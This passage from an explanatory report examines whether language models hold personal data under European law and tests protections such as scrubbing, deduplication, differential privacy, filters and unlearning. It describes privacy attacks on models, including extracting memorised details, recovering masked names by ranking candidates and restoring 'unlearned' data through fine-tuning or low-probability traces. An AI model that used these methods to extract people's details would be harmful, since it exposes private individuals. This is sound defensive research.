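Its second argument is that extraction proves little. Some correct answers are coincidences. Deliberate extraction takes expertise and time, and confirming the result requires the original training text. Under European case law, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The paper suggests that extraction attacks may fail both conditions. It dismisses the $200 cost of the well-known attack on ChatGPT because it covered only the queries, not the researchers' work or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

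The first argument, that a model stores a name only as pieces, would apply equally to an ordinary database, which stores a name as numbers that stand for letters. The important question is whether the whole system connects a person with a fact. In the Hubble experiment, models that had trained on the invented biographies often enough could supply the randomly chosen birth dates in them, which general language patterns cannot explain. The paper also describes extraction as observed in fine-tuned models, but Carlini's group had already extracted personal details from GPT-2, which was only pretrained.

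The second argument is stronger for people like Oskarby. GPT-4o got very few birth dates right when it was tested on ordinary participants. But needing the training text to confirm an answer protects her less than the paper implies. A researcher needs that text to prove memorisation, but Oskarby can recognise her own birthday, and an employer may believe the answer without checking it.

*LLMs Are Not Databases*, a 2026 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. It accepts that models memorise some personal details, but argues that this is rare and mostly affects people with many pages written about them, and that the law should apply to what a system discloses. US federal law already works largely in this way. The health privacy law HIPAA, for instance, binds hospitals, insurers and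 their contractors, so it ordinarily doesn't apply when a developer outside those groups trains a model on a blog post about someone's illness.

Some of the brief's evidence is weaker than it appears. It cites 604 confirmed extractions among more than 600,000 outputs from GPT-2, or about 0.1 per cent. But Carlini's group checked only the 1,800 outputs it judged most promising, so 0.1 per cent is a minimum. The brief also lists telephone numbers among the predictable strings that models readily reproduce, but Pythia reproduced them far less often than email addresses. The brief is more convincing on invented claims. It points out that a false statement about a person doesn't prove that the model stored anything about them, and that the harm from such statements resembles defamation more than a data leak.

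The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected a general exemption for models in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant, given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training text directly from the model;
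- that a user could obtain such data through queries, whether intentionally or not.

Authorities must assess case by case whether a model is anonymous. The law professor Pesch (2025) explains in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to a German consultation, that this is awkward because the law treats a dataset as either anonymous or personal, while in practice the difficulty of identifying someone varies by degree. A model might therefore count as anonymous even if researchers can extract something from it, as long as identifying anyone is unlikely enough. Pesch thinks public general-purpose models fail this test, because researchers keep extracting personal data from them and a user may need only to type "Who is ...". The risk is much lower for a model that only transcribes voice messages inside an app.

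noyb takes a firmer line, holding that the GDPR applies to data inside a system just as it does to data that the system shows. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) also treats models as personal data, and traces the consequences as far as researchers who publish models on sites such as Hugging Face.

Opinion in Germany seems to have moved away from the Hamburg paper. The federal data protection authority, the BfDI (2025), stated in a press release that language models can reproduce personal information from their training text. It then consulted experts on how people could exercise their rights over memorised data. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) cover this question in their presentation of the results, *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that the Hamburg authority explicitly gave up its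 view at a court hearing in Cologne in 2025. This report is second-hand, but it is a reason not to quote the 2024 paper as the authority's current position.

### What courts have found

The Cologne hearing concerned Meta's plan to train its models on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused a consumer organisation's request for an injunction on 23 May 2025, four days before training began, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The case was about whether Meta could use the posts, so the refusal doesn't settle what the finished model contains. Pesch criticises the judgment for weighing the interests at stake based on unproven assertions.

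The clearest judicial finding on memorisation comes from a copyright case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple prompts had produced much of the text, and the judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They also ruled that the lyrics' presence in the models' parameters was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though a model stores text only as probabilities.

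This contradicts the technical premise of the Hamburg paper, but it doesn't decide the data protection question. Copyright protects the wording of a song, whereas the GDPR protects information about a person however it is worded. A court could find that a model had copied the Courier's report without deciding whether the model had separately learned that Oskarby was fined. The Munich court's reasoning about coincidence is also harder to apply to something as short as a birth date. The judgment came from a court of first instance, so a higher court could take a different view. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. That case involved a different kind of model and a UK statute.

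### What an erasure request can achieve

Suppose Oskarby asks a chatbot company to erase information about her fine. The table compares the two views of what a model contains, assuming her request is otherwise justified. The company could still argue that the public's interest in knowing about the fine outweighs her interest in having it erased, as a search engine can under the Google Spain ruling.

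| What the chatbot states | If models hold no personal data | If models can hold personal data |
|---|---|---|
| The real fine, from the parameters | The company must stop the statement | It must stop the statement and may have to change the model |
| An invented fraud conviction | The company must correct or remove the statement | The same, but noyb also asks for a change to the model |
| The real fine, from a web search | The company must stop the statement | The same, since the model is not the source |

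The Hamburg paper therefore still leaves her some rights. It says that people can demand access, correction and erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and it advises organisations to add their own filters. But if someone copies the model and runs it without the filter, the fine could reappear. Under the Hamburg view, merely storing that copy falls outside data protection law, and unlawful training doesn't make later use of the model unlawful.

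Under the EDPB's approach, Oskarby could ask for more, but the company might dispute that the model contains information about her fine at all. A few failed prompts wouldn't prove the company right, because another prompt might work. Pesch puts the burden on companies, which should have to produce research on the risks rather than unsupported claims. That seems fair, since they have the training text and the model's probabilities and she doesn't. A company could use these to test whether the true offence and date rank unusually high among plausible alternatives.

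Even a finding in her favour might not lead to a change in the model's parameters. Pesch considers removing data from a model laborious but usually possible, and warns that it can make other people's data easier to extract. Pesch also accepts that blocking the output may be enough in some cases, so the two sides may recommend the same filter. They still disagree about whether the company has done all it must once the filter is in place, and about who is responsible for copies of the model.

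If the chatbot took the fine from the Courier's online archive, Oskarby would also need to approach the newspaper or the search engine.

### How common the harm is

These cases don't show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many similar questions caused no harm. A case becomes public only if someone sees the answer, recognises that it concerns them, and is willing to attach their name to a story they may want people to forget. Novak, Dahl, Schrems and Olejnik all have a public profile, so the web contains more about them than about most people. They also knew how to get attention for a complaint.

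These filters can hide serious harm. An applicant who loses a job because a chatbot invented a conviction may never learn the reason. Holmen discovered the story about him only because he asked about himself, and the complaint doesn't mention anyone else receiving it. Other filters exaggerate the problem, because an invented double murder is much more likely to make the news than a wrong birthday. Counting articles doesn't help, since one case can produce many articles. The AI Incident Database's only report on Dahl is a Mashable article that repeats 404 Media's findings.

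Futurism's test comes closest to providing a rate, because it counted failures as well as successes. The chatbot gave current home addresses for ten of 33 names, or 30 per cent. If the names had been a random sample, the true figure would probably lie between 17 and 47 per cent. But the article doesn't describe a random selection, and the test covered one version of one chatbot, in a country where people-search sites are common.

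Measuring how often rare fabrications occur requires much larger samples. If testers asked about 300 randomly chosen people and found no invented crimes, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, a million questions about people would produce 10,000 false accusations. The companies could make a better estimate from the conversations they hold, but they would often need to know a person's real history to tell an invented conviction from a true one.

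## Trials of protection before and during training

Before training, a developer can mask personal details in the text or delete repeated passages. During training, the developer can limit how much any one text changes the model's parameters. Masking removes the personal details that the software finds, while dilution and changes to the training order leave them in the text.

### Finding and masking personal details

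Scrubbing software replaces the personal details in a text with placeholders. Email addresses and telephone numbers have regular formats, so a program can find them by searching for patterns of characters. Names and places don't, so developers use a named-entity recogniser, a model trained on text in which people have labelled names, places, organisations and dates. It uses the surrounding words to help distinguish the month in "born 3 April" from the woman in "April sang the solo".

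In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) combined existing recognisers to mask 21 kinds of detail with a single placeholder. A developer can instead use placeholders that give the type, such as "person" or "date", or replace each name with its own code wherever it occurs. A code preserves more of the text's meaning, but it also links every passage about a person, so anyone who recognises them in one passage can identify them in the others.

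Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured how well Presidio, a widely used Microsoft scrubber, finds personal details. They wrote invented ones into medical and legal conversations with a chatbot, so they knew what the scrubber should find. The table gives the medical results, and the legal ones were almost identical.

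| Kind of detail | Real details that Presidio masked | Masked items that were real details |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% |
| Telephone number | 99% | 99% |
| Name | 100% | 69% |
| Location | 62% | 56% |
| Date | 100% | 13% |

Presidio caught every date only by also masking much other text, including medication quantities and postcodes. But the 13 per cent figure may exaggerate the problem, because the invented details included birth dates but no treatment dates. In one sample conversation, a patient gives the day of an emergency department visit. If Presidio masked that day, the study probably counted the masking as a mistake, even though the day could reveal as much as a birth date.

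### Why an event can identify someone without a name

Lukas and colleagues give two examples of sentences with only the name masked. In one, somebody entered hospital on 23 May. In the other, somebody had chemotherapy at a particular hospital in May 2022. A coworker who remembers who was away from 23 May can fill in the name in the first example without a computer.

A model trained on the original sentence can help an attacker recover a name that has been masked. Lukas and colleagues designed an attack in which the attacker has the masked sentence and a list of candidate names. The attacker puts each name into the gap and chooses the one that leads the model to assign the whole sentence the highest probability. With GPT-2 Large, fine-tuned on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the attack chose the correct name from 100 candidates 70 per cent of the time.

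Masking the training text defeats this attack, but someone can still use other documents to try to recover the masked details. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) tested this on 127 cases from the same court in which people had masked the personal details by hand. Their program searches a collection of documents for passages that fit the words around a gap, and a small language model then proposes the missing text. When the collection held court summaries, legal reports and computer-written articles about the cases, the best version restored 15.3 per cent of the masked details exactly. When it also held the original judgments, the best version restored 57.2 per cent overall, and 81.5 per cent of the details that identify someone directly, such as names.

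A version of the language model that reasons before answering raised the best result from 48.7 to 57.2 per cent when the originals were available, but only from 14.5 to 15.3 per cent when they weren't. The figures count restored details rather than identified people, so the number of applicants a determined reader would name can't be inferred from them, though one correct name is enough to undo the anonymity of a judgment.

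The same applies to the Courier's report. With her name masked, it still describes a woman of 31 whom magistrates in Ellerwick fined for drink-driving on 12 June 2009, and the newspaper's own page gives her name. A scrubber could also mask the date, age and town. The remaining text would identify almost nobody, but a model could learn little about courts from it. Similarly, a model can't learn how long chemotherapy lasts from records without dates. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which covers the release of a dataset of personal memories, sets out a protocol for replacing names, organisations and places with placeholders. It warns that the resulting stories may still not be anonymous.

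### What scrubbing prevents and what it costs

Lukas and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on a scrubbed copy of the court cases. They recovered 23 per cent of the personal details from the model trained on the original text by generating about four million tokens. They recovered none from the model trained on the scrubbed copy, and when the attack had to pick the correct detail from 100 candidates, it was right 1 per cent of the time, no better than a random guess.

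These results are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers used the same software to mask the details and to search for leaks. If it fails to recognise a name, the name stays in the training text and also goes uncounted when the model repeats it. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite a recogniser that found 97 per cent of names in clinical records. If it missed each mention independently, a record with ten mentions of a patient's name would keep at least one of them with probability

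1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

In practice the misses probably cluster, since a recogniser that misses an unusual surname once is likely to miss it again. Most patients would then be better protected than this figure suggests, and a few with rare names would be much less protected.

Scrubbing was less effective at hiding whether a case was in the training text. It lowered the AUC of a membership test from 0.96 to 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

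The scrubbed model was also worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, was 16, compared with 9 for the unprotected model. Much of this increase comes from the missing details themselves, since masking personal details in the model's output, with the training text unchanged, raised perplexity to 14.

Furukawa and Oprea found a more practical drawback. Their 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well on general measures when trained on scrubbed text as when trained on the original. But when a user asked for, say, an email to a doctor that included their date of birth, the model trained on scrubbed text sometimes wrote a placeholder instead of the date. Its answers had no placeholders in 64.3 per cent of the medical exchanges that needed personal details and 84.8 per cent of the legal ones, compared with 100 per cent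 of both for the model trained on the original text.

Google's public description of its filtering is brief. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state in *VaultGemma* that the company removed "certain personal information or other sensitive data" from the text it used for its Gemma 2 models. They don't specify which kinds of information this covers, how the filter finds it or how much it misses, so outsiders can't tell whether a page like the choir's would have passed the filter. The statement is also about models from 2024 and may not describe what Google does now. In the Irish complaint, an AI company made a more specific promise to filter verified data out of future training, but it covered only one person.

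### Deleting repeated text

Deduplication doesn't require a developer to decide what is private. Software looks for repeated text of any kind and keeps one copy.

Exact-match deduplication deletes any run of at least 50 tokens that has already occurred elsewhere in the training data. It can find these runs quickly by sorting every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, which puts identical passages next to each other. According to *Merlin* (2026), Lee and colleagues showed in 2022 that this method cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold.

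Near matching compares whole documents. The software breaks each into short overlapping sequences of tokens and calculates the Jaccard similarity:

similarity = sequences found in both documents ÷ sequences found in either

Calculating this for every pair of web pages would take too long, so developers estimate it with MinHash. This method assigns a random number to each sequence and records the lowest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so repeating the process many times gives a good estimate. Some developers also compare numerical representations of what documents mean, which can catch a reworded copy.

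Changing a single token can keep two nearly identical short texts from being removed as duplicates. Suppose two websites carry a 100-token version of the Courier's report, and one has "32" for "31" in the middle. Each version contains 88 overlapping sequences of 13 tokens, and the changed token affects 13 of them. The two versions therefore share 75 of 101 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.74. The developers of SlimPajama, a large open collection of training text, removed documents only above 0.8, so both versions would have stayed. Exact matching of 50-token runs might catch these two, but not if a second change broke up every run of that length.

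Deduplication usually saves computing time and can improve the finished model, so developers have reasons besides privacy to use it. It protects privacy most when a text has many copies. In the Hubble experiment, the larger model showed clear traces of biographies that appeared 16 times in its training data and hardly any of those that appeared once. But deduplication always leaves one copy, so it would not have removed Oskarby's full date of birth, which was on only one page.

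### Near-copies that survive

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye of Imperial College London tested what happens when the surviving copies differ slightly (*Mosaic Memory*, 2024). They fine-tuned a model on books into which they had inserted artificial 100-token sequences. A membership test had an AUC of 0.90 when the books contained ten identical copies of a sequence and 0.59 when they contained one. When the researchers replaced four tokens in the repeated copies, the AUC was still 0.87.

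*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) extended the experiment to four small models from different developers. It expressed each near-copy's effect as a fraction of an exact copy's. For example, if ten near-copies make a sequence as easy to detect as six exact copies would, each near-copy counts as 0.6. The first two rows of the table give the range across models, and the other rows are for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters.

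| Change to a 100-token sequence | Worth of one near-copy |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| A random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| A tenth of token pairs put in reverse order | about 0.53 |
| Whole sequence reworded by another model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The models relied much more on shared words than on shared meaning. A reworded copy, which kept the meaning, counted for less than a copy in which 15 random tokens had made some phrases meaningless (0.43). The reworded copies that counted most kept the most of the original phrasing.

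To see how common near-copies are, the team chose 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama. On average, each also had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. The team extrapolated these figures from a search of 5 per cent of the collection. Deleting exact matches of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-copies per sequence within 20 edits. Deleting matches as short as 20 tokens would remove more of them, but would also leave gaps in documents and discard useful text.

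The university's announcement of the study, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), describes colleagues who each ask a chatbot for help with the same confidential project in different words. The experiments used artificial text and didn't test anything like this. They mostly measured whether a model had seen a sequence, although the researchers found a similar pattern when they tried to extract it.

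Near-copies also don't necessarily repeat the private details. One of the team's examples is a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow the same template with different names and figures. Two court reports can likewise share all their wording except the defendant's name, age and offence. The second report makes the phrasing of the first easier to memorise but adds no information about the first defendant. If a filter were strict enough to remove one of the reports, it would be more or less arbitrary whose conviction the model learned.

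The study may understate the risk when the same event is reported in different wordings. It tests whether the model recognises one particular wording, so it would miss the stronger recall of associations that rewording produced in the Hubble experiment.

### Limiting what one document can change

Differential privacy guarantees that a trained model would have been much the same without any one record. A training method satisfies it if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of possible outcomes,

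P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

Here e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) sets how much more likely the record can make any outcome, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. An epsilon of zero means that the record makes no difference beyond delta. The guarantee weakens quickly as epsilon grows. The outcome can be anything about the model, including an answer it later gives.

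Suppose a model trained without the choir's page would guess Oskarby's date of birth correctly once in 36,525 attempts. With an epsilon of 2, adding the page to the training data can multiply that probability by at most e², or about 7.4, raising it to 0.02 per cent. With an epsilon of 8, it can multiply the probability by at most about 2,981, raising it to 8 per cent. Delta is usually small enough to ignore in these calculations.

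Developers achieve this with a modified form of training, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example separately, calculate the gradient, the list of parameter changes that would lower the model's penalty on it.
3. If the gradient's overall length exceeds a fixed limit, scale it down to that limit. This is called clipping.
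4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and divide by the size of the batch.
5. Adjust the parameters by the result.

Clipping limits the influence of even a very unusual page, and the noise hides the influence that remains. The model still learns grammar and other common patterns because thousands of examples push the parameters in the same direction. Each training step adds to the total epsilon, which the software tracks, so more steps require more noise for the same guarantee.

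### People who appear in several documents

The guarantee covers one record, but a fact about a person may be in several. Suppose Oskarby's date of birth appears in *k* documents. Removing the first changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, removing the second by another e^ε, and so on. After all *k* removals,

P(outcome with all k) ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome with none) + a small term that depends on δ

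The guarantee for the fact is therefore about *k* times epsilon. With an epsilon of 2 per document and the same lucky guess as before, the limits are:

| Documents with the date | Epsilon for the date | Highest possible chance of stating it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.15% |
| 3 | 6 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10 | 60% |
| 6 | 12 | No limit |

These are worst cases, and a model may leak far less. Lukas and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a gap between the people who contribute data and the people the data describe. If several friends write that Jane Doe has cancer, differential privacy can hide which of them wrote it while the model still learns the diagnosis. A developer could treat everything about one person as a single record, but would first have to find it all, including posts that don't name them. Assuming large groups of related records everywhere would require so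 much noise that the model would become much less useful.

### A model trained privately from the start

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. It has 1 billion parameters and was at the time the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, each of which may hold several short documents or part of a long one.

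Repeated sequences count as separate units. Sinha and colleagues drew documents from most of their sources at most twice, but from some up to seven times. The choir's page would have an epsilon of 4 if it were drawn twice and 14 if it were drawn seven times. At 14, the guarantee sets no limit on whether the model states the date, even though only one website published it.

In tests, the model did better than the guarantee requires. The team prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and compared its continuations with the next 50 tokens. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted continuations that differed by up to 10 per cent as matches. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some passages. This test would miss a birth date that the model paraphrased, but a model with so little verbatim memorisation would probably recall few such dates.

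VaultGemma recalls few facts of any kind. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, it scored 11.24, compared with 39.75 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 6.00 for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. Sinha and colleagues estimated that it was about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier. The method causes this loss of general knowledge because the training software treats a fact that appears on one page the same way whether it concerns a minor battle or someone's illness.

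Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that differentially private models tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with false statements. They had models write Wikipedia articles from their titles, then used another model to check each claim against the original article. For articles about AI, 43.2 per cent of claims by the differentially private VaultGemma were correct, compared with 51.9 per cent for the ordinary Gemma 3. For science articles, the figures were 39.5 and 50.4 per cent.

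They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts over 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, it learned facts that appeared once in each pass. With an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass, or 900 times in all. The experiment had only five facts at each frequency, but it suggests that differential privacy makes it hard for a model to learn anything specific. A stranger who asked such a model for Oskarby's birthday would probably not get the true date, but might well get a false one. If the stranger asked about her criminal record, an invented answer could harm her more than disclosure of her actual fine.

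As of late 2026, no open model larger than VaultGemma appears to have been privately pretrained. Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining in September, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) did the same in November. VaultGemma has less than a thousandth as many parameters as the largest open model, which was not trained this way.

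### Fine-tuning with differential privacy

Fine-tuning uses less text and a shorter training run, so private training is practical for more developers at this stage. In the 2023 trial by Lukas and colleagues, private training with an epsilon of 8 reduced the share of personal details they could recover from GPT-2 Large from 23 to 3 per cent. Their accuracy in picking the correct detail from 100 candidates fell from 70 to 8 per cent, and the membership test did no better than chance. The unprotected models leaked some details that appeared only once in the training text, but the private ones leaked none of these. Scrubbing the text before private training brought every measure down to chance or zero, with a perplexity of 16, compared with 14 for private training alone.

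Noor and colleagues varied repetition more systematically, fine-tuning four small models on text containing 800 email addresses and telephone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They trained each model normally, with clipping alone, and with clipping and noise at an epsilon of 5, then prompted it with the words before each detail. The table shows how many times details had to be repeated before a model reproduced at least half of them. The last two columns give accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score about 33 per cent.

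| Model | Copies, normal training | Copies, clipping alone | Copies, differential privacy | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 10 | 50 | Not reached | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 10 | 20 | Not reached | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 50 | 50 | Not reached | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma (1 billion) | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 54.1% | 32.4% |

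Clipping alone barely reduced accuracy, but its protection was unreliable. It delayed leaks from Llama and Gemma 2, yet at 50 copies Gemma 3 leaked 83.3 per cent of the details with clipping and 61.7 per cent without it.

With differential privacy, none of the 9,600 attempts succeeded. At 50 copies, the formal epsilon for a detail is 50 × 5, or 250, which guarantees nothing, so the method protected these details much better than could be guaranteed mathematically. Attempts using ten random samples for each detail also failed, as did attempts at epsilons of 3 and 8. A more persistent attacker might do better, and the researchers don't treat zero leaks as proof that leaks are impossible. The 3 per cent that Lukas and colleagues recovered doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because their main tests concerned names, which a model can produce by chance more easily than a telephone number.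 Their private model also never produced a real telephone number from the Enron emails.

The accuracy figures might make a company hesitate. Llama lost 31 percentage points, and VaultGemma did no better than guessing. Gemma 2, the largest of the four, lost 13 points. Bigger models may tolerate the noise better, but four models from two families are too few to establish this.

Private training also protects only the text used at that stage. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma in the normal way, it revealed 45.8 per cent of the new details that appeared 50 times, despite its private pretraining. Likewise, if a clinic privately fine-tunes an ordinary model on its patients' letters, the letters are protected, but anything the model had already memorised from the friend's blog post stays in its parameters.

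## Trials of protection after training

Suppose Oskarby discovers that a chatbot can state her date of birth, and she asks the company to stop it. The surest solution would be to train the model again without the choir's page, but that would cost far too much for a single request. The company has four cheaper options:

| Approach | What the company changes | What a stranger who asks for her birthday might get |
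|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Software that checks the model's answers | An error message |
| Trained refusal | The parameters, using examples of refusals | "I can't help with that" |
| Unlearning | The parameters, by raising the penalty on the true date | A wrong date or nonsense |
| Overwriting | The parameters, using text that gives a false date | The false date |

Researchers test all four in much the same way. They ask the model for the detail directly and indirectly, check whether someone with access to the parameters can still recover it, and measure what else the model has lost. They again use a model that never trained on the detail as the comparison.

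### Filtering names out of answers

In early December 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot stopped with an error message when it reached the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. The software developer Willison (2024) listed three more names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Many of these people had complained about false statements that ChatGPT made about them, and Hood, an Australian mayor, had settled with OpenAI out of court. Mind Matters quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy". OpenAI soon unblocked Mayer's name, but other names still caused the error, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

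Willison points out that the block affected only the consumer apps. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface did not encounter it, so the filter was separate from the model and the parameters had not changed.

A filter on a name also blocks far more than the disputed claims. Turley (2024) writes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that for more than a year, anyone who looked him up with ChatGPT got an immediate error. The filter blocked every true statement about his work along with the false claims about him. An article in the AI Incident Database (2024) describes the problems for people who share a blocked name. For instance, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Website owners could also stop ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a blocked name to it. For someone unknown, the publicity might be worse than the original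 problem, since the press was printing the blocked names within days.

A narrower filter could block only answers that contain both "Maren Oskarby" and "3 April 1978". This would let through answers about other people with her name, and it works well for dates because people write them in only a few ways. It works much less well for events. A chatbot could refer to her hospital stay as "three weeks on a ward", "a breakdown in 2014" or "the season she missed", and it could identify her as the Ellerwick alto instead of by name. A second language model could check the meaning of answers, but the company would first have to give it information about the hospital stay.

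### Training the model to refuse

Developers already fine-tune assistants to decline some personal questions. To meet a single request, they can write several questions about Oskarby's birthday, pair each with an answer such as "I don't know", and train the model on the pairs.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether training a model to refuse questions about a fact removes the fact or only hides it. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number, and fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, until the models gave every answer correctly. They then trained the models to refuse questions about one kind of detail for a few of these people, and examined the probabilities behind the refusals, considering only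 tokens that could form part of a valid answer.

The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. An error of 0 means every answer was correct, and 1 is the highest possible error.

| Detail | Error when asked normally | Error when limited to valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |

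For birth years, the error is the gap in years divided by 20, so an error of 0.03 means the model was off by about seven months on average. Random guesses within the range of years used would score about 0.49. The model had learned to answer "I don't know" while keeping almost all the birth years in its parameters.

This test requires the model's probabilities, so someone who only types questions into a chatbot can't run it. But refusals can fail in ordinary use too. ChatGPT refused to give out addresses in one journalist's test and complied in another's. Refusals can also reveal information. If a chatbot answers questions about most people's health but declines to discuss Oskarby's, a suspicious employer may draw the right conclusion. To avoid this, a company has to make its chatbot refuse such questions about everyone, including people who never objected.

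### Unlearning by raising the penalty

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the model's penalty on each token. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, adjusts them to raise the penalty on chosen text, such as a sentence that gives Oskarby's birthday.

The penalty has no maximum, which makes this method hard to control. Even when the probability of "1978" has fallen to one in a million, for a penalty of 13.8, the software can keep pushing. The same parameters also serve grammar and other people's birthdays, so these suffer if the training goes on too long. Many versions therefore add a second term to protect the rest of the model's knowledge:

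quantity to minimise = λ × (average penalty on text to keep) − (average penalty on text to forget)

The weight λ sets the importance of the text the model should retain. Another version keeps the model's probabilities on that text close to their original values. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead weakens the push away from the unwanted answer as that answer becomes less likely.

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of these methods on personal details. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on news articles and on personal details from the Enron emails, then applied 19 methods to remove the details. In the results below, each method had access to 20 per cent of the details it was supposed to remove. The percentages show how many of these the model still revealed when asked directly, when the prompt included a few examples, and after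 further fine-tuning on 50 examples. The last column shows how much the model's answers to questions about the news overlapped with the correct answers.

| Model | Asked directly | Examples in prompt | After fine-tuning | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Never trained on the details | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
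| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| Trained to say "I don't know" | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% | 29.0 |
| Trained to prefer other answers | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| Random substitute answers | 30.7% | 38.1% | 25.9% | 29.1 |
| Changed internal activations (RMU) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

Gradient ascent and NPO worked well against direct questions and did little or moderate harm to the model's answers about the news, but fine-tuning then brought back most of the details. The gradient ascent figure came after ten passes through the 50 examples, while the model that never saw the details had only three, so the extra training may explain some of the gap between them. NPO also had only three passes, yet its 56.8 per cent is more than four times the 13.1 per cent that guessing can explain.

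Chen and colleagues compared the models layer by layer and found that most methods mainly alter the last layers and leave the middle ones nearly unchanged. RMU, which directly changes the numbers inside the model, resisted fine-tuning much better but ruined the model's answers about the news. Their own method, which alters several layers more gently, limited recovery to 30.4 per cent and did less damage than RMU.

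They repeated the test on dates and places of birth from biographies of invented authors. These details are closer to Oskarby's case than email addresses are. Before unlearning, the model gave 42.5 per cent of them correctly. Gradient ascent reduced this to zero, but fine-tuning brought it back to 26.2 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for a model that never trained on them. With NPO, the model gave 6.0 per cent when asked and 38.1 per cent after fine-tuning.

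### How a forgotten postcode can stand out

Gradient ascent, which trains a model to give a secret a lower probability, can leave a trace that points to the secret. Suppose a model has to supply one digit of a postcode. If it has learned nothing about the postcode, it should give each of the ten digits a probability of roughly 10 per cent. After gradient ascent on the true digit, that digit may have a far lower probability than the other nine, and anyone who can compare the probabilities will notice.

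Hu and colleagues used one form of gradient ascent to make a model forget postcodes. The model then answered questions about them with nonsense and seemed to have forgotten them completely. But by examining which letters and digits the model now considered least likely, the researchers recovered about 97 per cent of the characters correctly. The test covered only five people, but the same examination of a model that had never trained on the postcodes revealed nothing. NPO left a weaker trace, though the model's most probable postcodes were still closer to the true ones than the same number of random guesses.

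The researchers also report that settings that withstood their examination tended to damage the model, while less damaging settings tended to leave recoverable traces. A company that reports only how its chatbot answers direct questions may therefore overestimate how much it has removed.

### Damage to other knowledge

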